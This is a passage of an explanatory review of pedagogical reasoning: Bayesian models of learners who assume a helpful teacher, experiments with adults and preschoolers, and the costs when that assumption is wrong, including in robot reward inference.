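# Pedagogical reasoning in learners: the gains from assuming a helpful teacher, and what happens when the assumption is wrong

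## How a learner reads examples that someone chose

Pedagogical reasoning is the inference a learner makes when it assumes that a helpful person chose its examples. Most theories of learning in psychology and computer science assume that nobody selected the data to help the learner, as with the animals a child happens to meet or the photographs a program happens to collect. A teacher, however, knows the answer and can choose which true examples to show. A learner that knows this can learn both from the examples the teacher shows and from the ones the teacher left out.

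*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" with three numbers. Both 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 fit the concept, and they would be equally likely if someone drew three even numbers at random from a finite set, with replacement. But anyone who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2", so a sensible teacher of evenness avoids it. A learner who trusts the teacher to avoid 2, 2, 2 and then sees it can almost rule out "even numbers", although every number shown is even.

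Cognitive scientists study this kind of inference to explain how people, including small children, learn so much from so little. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence use it in machines that infer what a person wants from what the person does. In both settings, the learner gains by assuming something about how the other person behaves, and that assumption can be false. The person may have been doing a task without thinking of an audience, or may have taught carelessly. Researchers call a mismatch between the learner's model of the teacher and the teacher's real behaviour misspecification. When it occurs, the same reasoning that speeds up learning can make the learner confident in a wrong conclusion.

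### Where the examples come from

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, built the model that Ho and colleagues adapted. It begins with a learner who has a list of hypotheses, meaning candidate answers (rules, concepts or goals) of which one is true. The learner gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) before seeing anything. Then some data d arrive, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

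P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / [sum over all hypotheses h′ of P(d | h′) P(h′)]

The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of getting these data if h were true. It depends on both the hypothesis and how the examples were produced. Two learners with the same prior who see the same example can therefore reach different conclusions, without either making an error, if they have different beliefs about how it was produced.

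The smallest case that shows this has two items, a and b, and two hypotheses. Under h1 the concept contains only a, and under h2 it contains both a and b. The learner at first considers the hypotheses equally likely, then sees that a is an example of the concept.

Suppose someone picked an item at random from everything there is and then labelled it correctly as inside or outside the concept. Psychologists call this weak sampling. Shafto and colleagues picture a speaker who is thinking of "cat", points at a random object in the room, perhaps a desk, and reports that it is not one. With n objects in the room, each has probability 1/n of coming up whatever the concept is, so the only work the example does is to rule out hypotheses that contradict its label. Here both hypotheses agree that a belongs, and the learner stays at 1/2 for h1. (Had the draw landed on b, the label would have settled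 the matter.)

Under strong sampling, examples are drawn at random from within the concept. Each example then has probability one over the number of items in the concept, which favours smaller concepts. Item a was certain to come up under h1 and had an even chance under h2, so the posterior for h1 is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A learner that reasons this way is a literal learner, meaning it assumes the examples come from a process that involves no teaching. Each further draw of a halves the odds on h2, so the probability of h1 rises to 4/5 after two draws and 8/9 after three.

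Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, treat weak and strong sampling as the ends of a continuum, with a number θ for the share of examples that the learner regards as strongly sampled. For a and b, the posterior for h1 becomes (1 + θ) / (2 + θ), which runs from 1/2 under weak sampling to 2/3 under strong sampling. They use a mixture because examples in real life are seldom independent. For instance, someone new to beer whose first four are all Australian, at 4.5 or 4.6 per cent alcohol, would be rash to conclude that every beer lies between 4 and 5. In two experiments on simple generalisation, most people's answers fitted some mixture of the two, and the mixture differed a good deal from person to person.

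There is also direct evidence that people take into account who supplied an example. A widely discussed experiment on word learning found that people generalise more narrowly when the example comes from a knowledgeable teacher than when it comes from a source without knowledge. Lewis and Frank replicated the result in a series of five experiments, but with a smaller effect than the original. The effect looks real, but its size is less certain.

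### A teacher and a learner who model each other

Neither kind of random sampling describes a teacher, who wants the learner to end up believing the right thing and picks examples to that end. Shafto and colleagues put this into two equations. The teacher, who knows that h is true, picks among the examples consistent with h according to

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

where ∝ means "proportional to". The learner applies Bayes' rule with that teacher as the likelihood:

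P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe strongly in the truth, and the learner asks how likely such a teacher would be to show this example under each hypothesis. The exponent α measures how selective the teacher is. At α = 0 the teacher is equally likely to pick any consistent example, which is strong sampling again. At α = 1 the teacher picks each example in proportion to the belief it would produce, and as α grows the teacher nearly always shows the best one. Shafto and colleagues prefer this soft rule to one where the teacher always shows the best example, because a real teacher may misjudge what the learner already believes and such mistakes do less harm under the soft rule. They set α to 1 for all the results in their paper.

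Now consider a more selective teacher, with α = 4, who chooses between the same examples, a and b, with a literal learner in mind. If h1 is true, the teacher must show a, the only example available. If h2 is true, the literal learner would give h2 a probability of 1/3 after seeing a and 1 after seeing b. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives weights of 1/81 and 1, so the teacher shows a only 1 time in 82.

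A pedagogical learner, which assumes that such a teacher chose its examples, now sees a. The likelihood is 1 under h1 and 1/82 under h2, so the posterior for h1 is 1 / (1 + 1/82), or 82/83, just under 99 per cent. A literal learner would give h1 a probability of only 2/3 on the same evidence. The pedagogical learner is more confident because a teacher of h2 would almost certainly have shown b. A literal learner would need seven random draws, all of them a, to become this sure.

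For other values of α, the posterior for h1 is (3^α + 1) / (3^α + 2), which is 4/5 at α = 1 and 10/11 at α = 2. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on α, which describes the teacher and which the learner usually has to guess.

### One round or many

The calculation above models a literal learner (L0), a teacher who chooses examples for that learner (T1), and a pedagogical learner who expects that teacher (L1). Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, use these labels and stop at L1. They note that more levels are possible but that the computation becomes heavy, because each level has to run the one below it many times.

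Once the learner expects help, the teacher should choose with that expectation in mind, the learner should expect that, and so on, in principle without end. Shafto and colleagues define their solution as the fixed point of this process, where one more round changes nothing. They illustrate it with a "line game", in which the learner must work out which segment of a line the teacher is thinking of from a pair of labelled points. For one of the segments, three pairs fit. The first would make a literal learner certain of the segment, and after either of the others the learner would give it a probability of 1/2. A random teacher shows the first pair a third of the time. After one round of the recursion, at α = 1, the teacher shows it half the time, and the probabilities take further rounds to settle.

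In the example with a and b, at α = 1, the chance that a teacher of h2 shows a falls from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/6, then 1/8, and approaches zero. At α = 4, it falls from 1/2 to 1/82 in the first round and to about one in 47 million in the second. In the limit, a teacher of h2 always shows b and a learner who sees a is certain of h1, so the two share something like a code. Shafto and colleagues' claim is about this solution, which people might reach by a quicker route than thinking through the rounds.

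The recursion can have more than one fixed point. Suppose a teacher has α = 1/2, and so leans only weakly toward good examples. If the recursion starts from random choice, it settles where a teacher of h2 shows a with probability 1/3 and a learner who sees a gives h1 probability 3/4. But there is another fixed point where a teacher of h2 never shows a, because if learners never expect a from a teacher of h2, that teacher has no reason to show it. Which one a pair reaches depends on where the reasoning starts. Shafto and colleagues start it from ordinary random sampling.

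The other complication is that extra rounds of reasoning do not always improve communication, contrary to a common conjecture. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) showed this in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*. They analysed the same recursion in the Rational Speech Act framework, a model of conversation in which a speaker picks words for a listener as a teacher picks examples for a learner. Extra rounds can fail to help because the speaker's rule trades success against the effort of choosing precisely. In the basic version of the model, with as many words as meanings, the best arrangement is perfect communication when α is at least 1. When α is below 1, the recursion ends at something less informative, as it does for a and b at α = 1/2.

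They also compared the model with data from an online game in which people guessed which object an ambiguous description referred to. The standard model matched people's answers best after a single round (α = 0.9, correlation 0.98), and its predictions got worse after the first few rounds. A variant did about as well at five rounds (correlation 0.97), so the experiment does not show how many rounds of reasoning people use. Still, it gives little support for assuming that people reach the fixed point, and a learner who assumes they do will be more certain than one who assumes a single round.

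### From labelled examples to behaviour

People reveal much through their actions, without labelling any items. When a learner learns from actions, its hypotheses are reward functions, which are rules that score states or actions and so define what an agent is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind observed behaviour, usually from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic among the applications of IRL.

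To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs a likelihood: how probable is this action if the person has that reward function? The standard answer starts from the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, which is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. The person then chooses according to

P(a | s, reward function) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

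Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so the person favors better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person nearly always takes the best action. With β = 1, an action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth two points more is about 7.4 times as likely.

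Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula as the one that assumes the least about a person beyond their settling for a nearly best option on average. They also stress that a demonstration is an implicit choice among all the paths the person could have taken. The learner has to supply this set of paths itself, and its inference may suffer if it gets the set wrong.

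Bayesian IRL combines a prior over reward functions with the Boltzmann likelihood to produce a posterior. The posterior is useful because demonstrations rarely single out one reward function. Bajgar and colleagues point out that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the learner traditionally has to solve the planning problem again for many candidate reward functions.

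A Boltzmann-rational person acts to accomplish a task, not to teach the learner. *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, shows how much that matters with a box that has two buttons. Bob presses both at once and a light comes on. The light might need only the first button, only the second, or both. If the learner considers only the physical evidence, these three possibilities remain equally likely. If Bob knows how the box works and simply wants the light on, he would have had to press both buttons if both were necessary, but could have pressed just one if one were enough. Assuming he chooses evenly among the presses that work, the probability that both are necessary rises to 1/2, and the probability for each single button falls to 1/4. But if Bob is showing the learner how the box works, pressing both would be a poor way to teach that one button is enough, so the learner can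 be nearly certain that the light needs both.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a case with the same structure as the two-hypothesis example. A robot watches a person cross a garden to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement, which is always allowed, is item a, and grass is item b. If grass is off limits, the person takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher, who just does the task, is equally likely to take either. At an even prior, a robot that assumes a literal teacher and sees the person on the pavement therefore gives "grass is off limits" a probability of 2/3. A pedagogical teacher who knows that grass is allowed would walk on it to show this, so a robot that expects a pedagogical teacher is much more confident that grass is off limits when it sees the person on the pavement.

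Ho and colleagues keep the form of the teacher's equation but replace examples with demonstrations and hypotheses with reward functions. The model first computes how a Boltzmann-rational person would behave under each candidate reward function. It then lists the demonstrations, up to some maximum length, that are not too improbable under at least one candidate, and computes the probabilities a literal observer would assign to the candidates after seeing each demonstration. Finally, it raises those probabilities to the power α to get the teacher's choice. Such a demonstrator may take a longer route than necessary because the detour rules out a rival goal.

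Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that a literal learner could not make up the difference even if the person were a flawless expert. They study assistance games, in which a person knows the goal and a robot must infer it while helping. In their example, the two build a figure from blocks, and at a certain point one target shape requires a block at the side while the other allows a block at the side or on top. Let p be the robot's prior for the shape that requires the side block. After the person puts a block there, a literal robot's belief in that shape approaches 2p / (1 + p) as the person's choices approach perfection. At even odds, that limit is 2/3, and greater skill cannot raise it.

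Because of this ceiling, if p is below 1/3, the belief stays under one half even after the correct move, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that reasons pedagogically avoids this error. For a class of games in which each goal can have an action that identifies it, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a single round of the recursion reaches an optimal equilibrium, so more rounds are unnecessary.

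### What a wrong assumption costs

All of this assumes that the learner is right about the teacher. The table shows what happens when each of the two learners is paired with each of two teachers, one selective (α = 4) and one who picks at random among the consistent examples. The learner's error is measured by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true hypothesis, in units called nats. A learner who was certain and right scores 0, one who stayed at even odds scores 0.693, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true hypothesis approaches zero. The table averages over h1 and h2, each true half the time, and includes two other measures.

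| Teacher | Learner | Expected log loss (nats) | How often the learner's best guess is right | Average probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Pedagogical | 0.033 | 99.4% | 0.988 |
| Selective | Literal | 0.209 | 99.4% | 0.829 |
| Random | Literal | 0.477 | 75% | 0.667 |
| Random | Pedagogical | 1.111 | 75% | 0.747 |

On log loss, matched trust does best and misplaced trust does worst, an ordering that Milli and Dragan proved for cooperative games in general. Nearly all the loss in the bottom row comes from cases where h2 is true and the random teacher shows example a, which it does half the time. The pedagogical learner then gives h2 a probability of only 1/83, for a loss of 4.42 nats. Its average loss of 1.111 is worse than the 0.693 of a learner who ignored the example.

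The pedagogical learner also loses more when its assumption is wrong than it gains when it is right. With a selective teacher it does 0.176 nats better than the literal learner, but with a random teacher it does 0.634 nats worse, a loss about three and a half times the gain. A learner unsure which kind of teacher it has would need to be at least 78 per cent confident that the teacher is selective before the pedagogical assumption helped on average.

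The other columns score the learners by their best guesses. Both learners consider h1 the most probable hypothesis after a, and both are certain of h2 after b. Their best guesses are therefore always the same, and how often they are right depends only on the teacher. The only harm from misspecification in this example is overconfidence, which this score does not measure. Milli and Dragan also score their learners by whether the most probable reward function is the true one, but their tasks have eight reward functions and longer demonstrations, so the two learners' best guesses can differ.

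In the last column, the pedagogical learner scores higher even when the teacher is random, 0.747 against 0.667. A learner can raise its score on this measure by treating its most probable hypothesis as certain, and a drop in probability from 1/3 to nearly zero lowers the score only modestly.

The right measure depends on what the learner does with its beliefs. Suppose the robot in the garden asks the owner about the grass whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure. After seeing the person walk along the pavement once, the literal robot asks. The pedagogical robot doesn't ask, because its confidence is already 82/83. If the person was only crossing the garden, the pedagogical robot may keep off a lawn that it was free to use.

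## The rectangle game: people learning from chosen points

Shafto and Goodman introduced the model of teacher and learner in a 2008 conference paper, *Teaching games*, and Shafto and colleagues published the full version, with three experiments, in 2014. Psychologists had already argued that teaching is what lets people build up knowledge over generations, but nobody had worked out formally how learning from examples a person picks differs from learning from examples that come up by chance. Testing a formal account required tasks in which the experimenters knew which hypotheses people had in mind. In a teaching game, some participants know the answer and choose examples for someone else, while others see examples and guess the answer.

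### Why two corners are enough

In the rectangle game, the teacher sees a rectangle on a square board and clicks on points to help a learner find it. A green circle appears if the point is inside the rectangle and a red X if it is outside. The learner sees only the marks and draws the rectangle they think the teacher was shown.

To model the game, Shafto and colleagues divided the board into 6 by 6 squares and allowed rectangles between two and five squares on a side. That gives 196 possible rectangles, all equally likely at the start. If the true rectangle is a 3 by 3 block that begins one square in from the left and bottom edges, two green marks in its opposite corners are consistent with 25 of the 196. Two green marks on the centre square and the one to its right are consistent with 80. No other pair of points inside the block rules out as many rectangles as opposite corners. Even so,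 a learner who assumes weak sampling has no reason to prefer any of the 25, and one who assumes strong sampling gives the true rectangle a probability of only about one in eight.

A learner who expects the teacher to mark opposite corners can do much better. Only one of the 25 rectangles, the one that fits tightly around the two marks, has them in opposite corners. A teacher who expects the learner to draw the tightest rectangle should mark opposite corners, so the two strategies form a fixed point of the model.

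A learner without this understanding generally needs six well-placed points to be certain of the rectangle: green marks at two opposite corners and a red one just outside each side. Random clicks would take a long time to produce all six. Even the two corners are unlikely to come up by chance, since only 2 of the 630 possible pairs of squares are opposite corners of this block.

The argument assumes a teacher who always marks the corners, but Shafto and colleagues' predictions use the softer rule with α = 1. They did not fit α to the data, so their results can show whether people choose and infer as the model describes, but not how selective human teachers are.

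### What teachers chose

Eighteen undergraduates at the University of Louisville acted as teachers and marked two points for each of 30 rectangles. Shafto and colleagues divided each rectangle into a 3 by 3 grid and compared the density of marks in the four corner cells with the density in the other five. After adjusting for area, random clicking would give each group of cells a proportion of 0.5. The teachers' proportions were 0.87 for the corners and 0.13 for the rest. When they marked points outside the rectangle, they put them close to its edge. Of three bands between the rectangle and the side of the board, the nearest had a proportion of 0.97, the middle one 0.03 and the farthest 0. The model had predicted both patterns.

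The next experiment replaced rectangles with a category that has no sharp edge. Twenty-eight undergraduates at Berkeley saw 27 cards, each showing a line. The lines ranged from 8 to 22 millimetres, and lengths near the average of 14.5 were the most common. Acting as teachers, the students had to pick three cards that would show someone else how the lengths were distributed. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, as the pedagogical model predicts, because such a set conveys both the centre and the extent of the category. Three cards drawn at random from the 27 would include one of each about 18 per cent of the time. The pedagogical model fitted the 28 choices significantly better than random sampling from the category did.

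In the last experiment, 30 Louisville students taught how three variables affect one another. In a "common effect" structure, either of two variables can turn on the third. In a "chain", the first turns on the second, which turns on the third. In a "common cause", one variable turns on both of the others. The links were unreliable. In the model, each link worked 90 per cent of the time, and a variable came on by itself 5 per cent of the time. A teacher could turn on two variables, one after the other, and the learner would see what happened.

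For a common effect, the best choice is to turn on each of the two causes. For a chain, it is to turn on the first variable and then the middle one. Turning on the middle variable should turn on the last but not the first. No pair of choices fully identifies a common cause, and the model ranks turning on the cause twice highest. The model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.96 for the common effect, 0.94 for the chain and 0.97 for the common cause.

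A good example also depends on what the learner can perceive. Shafto and colleagues applied the model to an older study in which people taught categories of shapes that were hard to tell apart. Those teachers preferred examples well away from the boundary, whereas rectangle teachers placed outside points close to the edge. The model produced a similar preference for distant examples once it allowed for learners misperceiving shapes near the boundary and putting them in the wrong category.

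### What learners inferred

The rectangle experiment had three groups of learners. The first group of 18 had already acted as teachers, and the second group of 26 only learned. The experimenters told both groups that a teacher had chosen the points. The remaining 29 learners clicked on two points they chose themselves and found out whether each was inside the rectangle.

With two green marks, both groups who believed in a teacher drew rectangles with the marks in the corners. The group who chose their own points showed no significant preference for corners. With red marks, the learners who believed in a teacher drew the edge of the rectangle close to the marks, and the others did not do so reliably.

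This comparison is limited as evidence about belief because the groups also saw different points. For learners who believed a teacher had chosen their points, a computer generated the points by placing a set of patterns at random on the board. The other learners saw the points they had clicked on. Any difference between the drawings might therefore come partly from the points. Shafto and colleagues also measured only where the marks fell within the rectangle each learner drew, not how close that drawing came to a true rectangle.

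The causal experiment is cleaner because everyone received the same booklet of ten scenarios. Sixty people, half of whom had just been teachers, believed a teacher had chosen which variables to turn on. Another 26 believed the choices came from someone trying to work out the structure. Each person rated 12 possible structures from 0 to 100.

In one scenario, someone turns on the same variable twice, and all three variables come on both times. A common cause and a chain explain this equally well. But a teacher with a chain in mind would probably have turned on the middle variable the second time, so the repetition suggests a common cause. Learners who believed a teacher was choosing the variables favoured the common cause, and the others had no significant preference.

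In another scenario, the first choice turns on everything and the second turns on only itself. Even people who did not believe a teacher had made the choices significantly favored the common cause in this scenario. Across the two scenarios, learners who had taught favored it clearly more than those people did (p < 0.01), while learners who had not taught favored it only marginally more (p = 0.054).

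Having taught first also mattered in two other scenarios that contained a surprise, such as a variable that came on the first time but not the second. Only people who had already taught used the teacher's choices to interpret these scenarios. In the rectangle game, when one mark was green and the other red, former teachers tended to put the green mark in a corner of their rectangle, while people who had only been learners tended to do the opposite.

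Shafto and colleagues suggest that working out what a teacher would do is demanding, and that people who have just taught can instead remember what they chose. If so, telling someone that a helpful teacher picked the examples is not always enough to make them a pedagogical learner, because they also need some idea of how such a teacher would choose.

### The same lines with two different stories

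Ouyang and Frank, who later extended this work to teaching text patterns, describe a stronger control, in which learners in the rectangle game did worse when they received helpful points but believed the points were random. They cite the 2014 paper, but its rectangle experiment has no such condition. The control is in the line-length experiment, which measured how broadly people generalised, not how well they did.

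Eighty-four learners each saw three lines from the category, either one of 11 sets that teachers had picked or one of 12 sets drawn at random. Whichever kind of set a learner saw, the experimenters said either that a previous participant had selected the lines to teach the category or that the lines were a random sample. This gave four conditions, and in two of them the learners were told something false. The learners then rated from 0 to 10 how likely each of nine more lines, from 1 to 28 millimetres long, was to belong. The more widely someone spread their ratings, the broader the category they had inferred.

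| How the three lines were chosen | What the learner believed | Breadth of the inferred category |
|---|---|---|
| By a teacher | Random sample | Broadest |
| At random | Random sample | Second broadest |
| By a teacher | Chosen by a teacher | Second narrowest |
| At random | Chosen by a teacher | Narrowest |

The model had predicted this order. The story had a significant effect (p < 0.005), and so did the way the lines were really chosen (p < 0.05), with no sign that one effect depended on the other. People drew different conclusions from the same lines when they heard a different account of where the lines came from, but the tests do not establish that each row differs from the next.

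The order makes sense given what teachers do. If a teacher picks lines of 8, 14.5 and 22 millimetres to show the extremes and the middle, their standard deviation is about 7 millimetres, twice that of the whole category. Someone who takes them for a random sample will think that lines in the category vary much more than they do. Ouyang and Frank have this case in mind, and their word "suffered" is a fair guess, since too broad a category would include lines that do not belong. But Shafto and colleagues do not report how accurate the ratings were.

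The bottom row is the most relevant to misspecification because its learners trusted a teacher who did not exist. Three lines drawn at random from this category typically span about 6 millimetres, while the full set spans 14, so a learner who believes that the shortest and longest of the three mark the limits will reject many lines that belong. People in this condition did infer the narrowest categories, an error in the direction the model predicts for misplaced trust. The experiment does not show how much accuracy they lost. No condition in the rectangle experiment tests the same mistake, because every learner there who believed in a teacher saw points arranged by the computer rather than random ones.

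### Playing with a real partner

*Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations* (Warner, Stoess and Shafto, 2011) gave each learner a partner in the room and scored whether the learner was right, neither of which the three earlier experiments did. Pairs played a game with a boat hidden behind three windows. The boat could fill all three windows, two neighbouring ones or just one, which made six possibilities. One player knew the boat's size and position and chose which window to keep covered. The other saw what was behind the remaining two and bet up to five points on whether the covered window hid boat or water.

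Sixty-four students played 48 rounds in pairs. In half the pairs, the informed player was a teacher who shared a score with the learner. In the other half, the informed player earned points only when the learner was wrong. Everyone knew which game they were playing. Warner and colleagues modelled the misleading player with the same equation as the teacher but set α to −1, so the more an example would help the learner, the less likely the player would be to show it.

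When the boat filled all three windows, teachers covered the middle one 98 per cent of the time, which left boat visible at both ends and only one possible answer. Misleading players covered an end 99 per cent of the time, which left two possible answers. For teaching, the model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's choices and at 0.98 with learners' guesses. For misleading, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.93.

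Learners scored 0.87 with a teacher and 0.51 with a misleading player, on a scale where 1 means betting everything on the right answer and 0.5 means not betting either way. Most of this gap probably comes from the evidence. A teacher can settle the answer for the large boat and the three small ones, whatever the learner believes about the teacher. Only the two medium boats always leave two possibilities. A learner who ignored the teacher's intentions, betting everything when certain and nothing otherwise, would score 5/6, or 0.83.

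The medium boats are where knowing the teacher's intentions can help the learner. If the learner sees boat on the left and in the middle, the boat might be the large one or a medium one. But a teacher with the large boat would have covered the middle, so the right-hand window should hide water. Learners with a teacher got better at the medium boats as the game went on, while learners with a misleading player did not improve significantly. The teachers also became more predictable. At the start, 3 of 15 made the same choice three times running for a medium boat, and by the end 12 of 15 did. The pairs seem to have developed some of their understanding through play.

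In a second version of the game, the learners did not know whether their partner was helping. They still scored 0.80 with a teacher and 0.46 with a misleading player, and afterwards they rated the teachers as more helpful. Warner and colleagues excluded 15 pairs because at least one player seemed to have misunderstood the instructions, so these scores come from the people who coped best with the uncertainty.

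### When teacher and learner consider different answers

In the boat game, both players had a sheet showing all six possibilities, and in the rectangle game, everybody knew the answer was a rectangle. Real teachers and learners seldom share a complete list of hypotheses, so a learner can be right that the teacher is helpful but wrong about which alternatives the teacher was trying to rule out.

*Sampling assumptions*, a textbook chapter, describes a study of this problem led by Rosie Aboody. Twenty people chose examples to teach a rule, and 200 others tried to learn it. Only about half of the learners fully succeeded. The researchers then gave the teachers' examples to the model and varied the number of rules it considered. With 55 rules or fewer, the model assigned the correct rule a probability of at least 95 per cent for 75 per cent of the teachers' sets. With 95 rules, the share of sets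 fell to 55 per cent, close to the human result. The researchers concluded that the learners were probably considering a larger and more complex set of rules than the teachers had in mind. The examples were good at ruling out the alternatives the teachers had thought of, but did not rule out some others.

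## Preschoolers and a toy with hidden functions

In the line-length experiment, people who wrongly believed that a teacher had picked their examples inferred the narrowest categories, but nobody measured what harm the mistake did. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues measured such a harm in young children in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011). An adult showed each child one of a toy's four functions, then left the child to play. Children discovered fewer of the other functions when they had good reason to think that the adult was teaching them and had finished the lesson.

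### What it means to see only one function

An adult who knows a toy well and wants a child to understand it would show the child everything interesting it does. If she shows one function and stops, there is probably nothing else to find. The child learns about the untouched parts of the toy from what the adult leaves out.

Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks or that it squeaks and does three other things, and that a teaching adult shows either the squeak alone or everything the toy does. If the toy only squeaks, these are the same demonstration. If it has four functions, a literal learner would give the truth a probability of 1/2 after seeing only the squeak and 1 after seeing all four. Under the teacher model described earlier, an adult with a selectivity of α = 1 would then show only the squeak 1 time in 3, and an adult with α = 4 would do so 1 time in 17.

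A pedagogical learner that sees only the squeak gives "the toy only squeaks" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4, if it assumes α = 1, and 17/18, or about 94 per cent, if it assumes α = 4.

If the adult pulls the tube by accident, the tube squeaks whether or not the other parts do anything, so the child's estimate stays at 1/2. It should also stay at 1/2 if the adult is teaching but has to leave after showing the first function, because the adult would have shown only that function with either toy.

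Bonawitz and colleagues apply the argument to a toy with many parts, of which an unknown number do something. Trying parts at random gives information only about the parts tried. But a teacher should show the parts that work, because they are rare and the learner can infer more from them than from inert parts. She should also show all of them, because leaving any out would make the learner spread its belief over more possibilities.

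### The same squeak in different circumstances

The toy was a set of coloured plastic pipes on a board. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A button hidden inside a blue tube lit up the tube's far end, a yellow pad played notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

The participants were 85 children aged four to six (mean age 58 months) at a science museum. The adult told 25 of them that she would show them how her toy worked, pulled a tube to make it squeak, said that this was how it worked and did it again. Another 20 saw and heard the same, but the adult then broke off, saying that she had forgotten to write something down and had to do it right away. For 20 more, she said she had just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by accident, acted surprised and pulled it again. The last 20 were shown no function. In every condition, the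 adult then invited the child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

| What the child saw | Play time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

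On each measure, the taught children differed significantly from the other groups taken together. Bonawitz and colleagues also take these tests to show that the other groups did not differ from one another, but the tests only compare the taught children with the average of the rest. The play times give some reason for caution about that conclusion, since the children who saw the accident played only slightly longer than the taught children.

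In the first minute of play, the taught children averaged 3.16 kinds of action, against 3.75 to 4.90 in the other groups, so they did not try fewer things only because they stopped sooner. The surprise of an accidental squeak does not explain the gap either, because children who saw no demonstration also explored widely.

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. Children in this group had the same teacher, words and squeak as the taught children, and the only difference was that the adult was interrupted instead of choosing to stop. They found nearly twice as many other functions as the taught children.

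### What the lesson gained and what it cost

Two years earlier, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues had published a smaller version of the experiment under the same main title, with 48 children and no interrupted lesson. It included a test of what the children had learned. After each child finished playing, the adult hid the toy behind a screen, produced each of the four effects in turn and asked the child to make it happen.

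All the taught children could make the toy squeak, compared with 88 per cent of those who had seen the accident and 25 per cent of those who had seen no demonstration. Success rates for the other three functions were 20 per cent after a lesson, 46 per cent after an accident and 40 per cent after no demonstration. The published statistics treat each child's three answers as independent, which they probably were not, so the evidence for these differences is somewhat weaker than it looks.

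Of the toy's four functions, the taught children knew about 1.6 on average, those who saw the accident 2.3 and those who saw no demonstration 1.5. Compared with children who saw no demonstration, the taught children knew the squeak more often, by three quarters of a function per child, but knew about 0.6 fewer of the other functions. Children who saw the accidental demonstration learned the squeak nearly as well without knowing fewer of the others. Seeing the squeak therefore did not hold the taught children back, and the reason was probably what they took the lesson to imply about the rest of the toy.

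The same inference would have helped them if the lesson had been complete, because there would have been nothing left to find. If the toy only squeaked, a child who stopped looking after the demonstration would save the time otherwise spent prodding pipes that do nothing. If the adult showed all four functions, the child would learn more in about a minute than the children left to themselves discovered in over three minutes of play.

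In the experiment, the adult knew about all four functions and deliberately showed only one, which Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge was deceptive. The children's reasoning was sound, in that a perfect Bayesian with the same beliefs about her would have drawn the same conclusion. But they falsely believed that she had finished showing what the toy could do.

A child can protect itself by being less sure that the lesson was complete. In the example above, with α = 4, a child who is certain that it was complete sees only a 1/18 chance, or about 6 per cent, that there is more to find. If the child allows a 1 in 10 chance that the adult had to stop after one function, however many functions the toy had, the probability rises to 13 per cent. If the child thinks complete and incomplete lessons are equally likely, it rises to 35 per cent, which gives the child a much better reason to try the other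 pipes.

In the earlier paper, Bonawitz and colleagues respond to the objection that the experiment shows only the effects of bad teaching. They argue that outside the laboratory the set of things to learn is neither fixed nor finite, so every lesson leaves something out. Even a teacher who knew all four functions could not know what a child might discover by trying something new. They suggest letting children explore before teaching them, especially where the teacher knows little or the subject is largely unexplored. The reply is fair, but a lesson can leave things out without misleading anyone if those things are not worth the effort of finding.

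### Overhearing a lesson meant for someone else

A teacher chooses examples to suit a particular learner. An onlooker can therefore draw the same conclusions from the lesson if they know about as much as that learner, but not if they know much more or less. Bonawitz and colleagues tested this using the same toy with another 64 children, whose mean age was 61 months. Some received the complete lesson themselves. Others watched from about two metres away while the adult gave it to another child or to their own parent. The rest watched the adult make the toy squeak for her own enjoyment, so in this report's terms she was a literal teacher.

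| What the child saw | Play time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson to the child | 70 | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Lesson to another child | 105 | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Lesson to a parent | 84 | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| Adult playing for herself | 125 | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Play time did not differ reliably this time, but on the other measures, children who were taught directly or overheard another child being taught explored less than those who saw a parent being taught or an adult playing. Eye contact or a teacherly tone directed at the child does not easily explain this, because children who overheard another child's lesson received neither.

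Children may have found another child more interesting to watch than their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues cannot fully exclude this, but they note that children learned the squeak equally well in both cases. That only partly rules out this explanation, because the squeak was easy to learn. In the earlier study, most children could reproduce it after seeing what looked like an accident.

### Younger children, other countries and other toys

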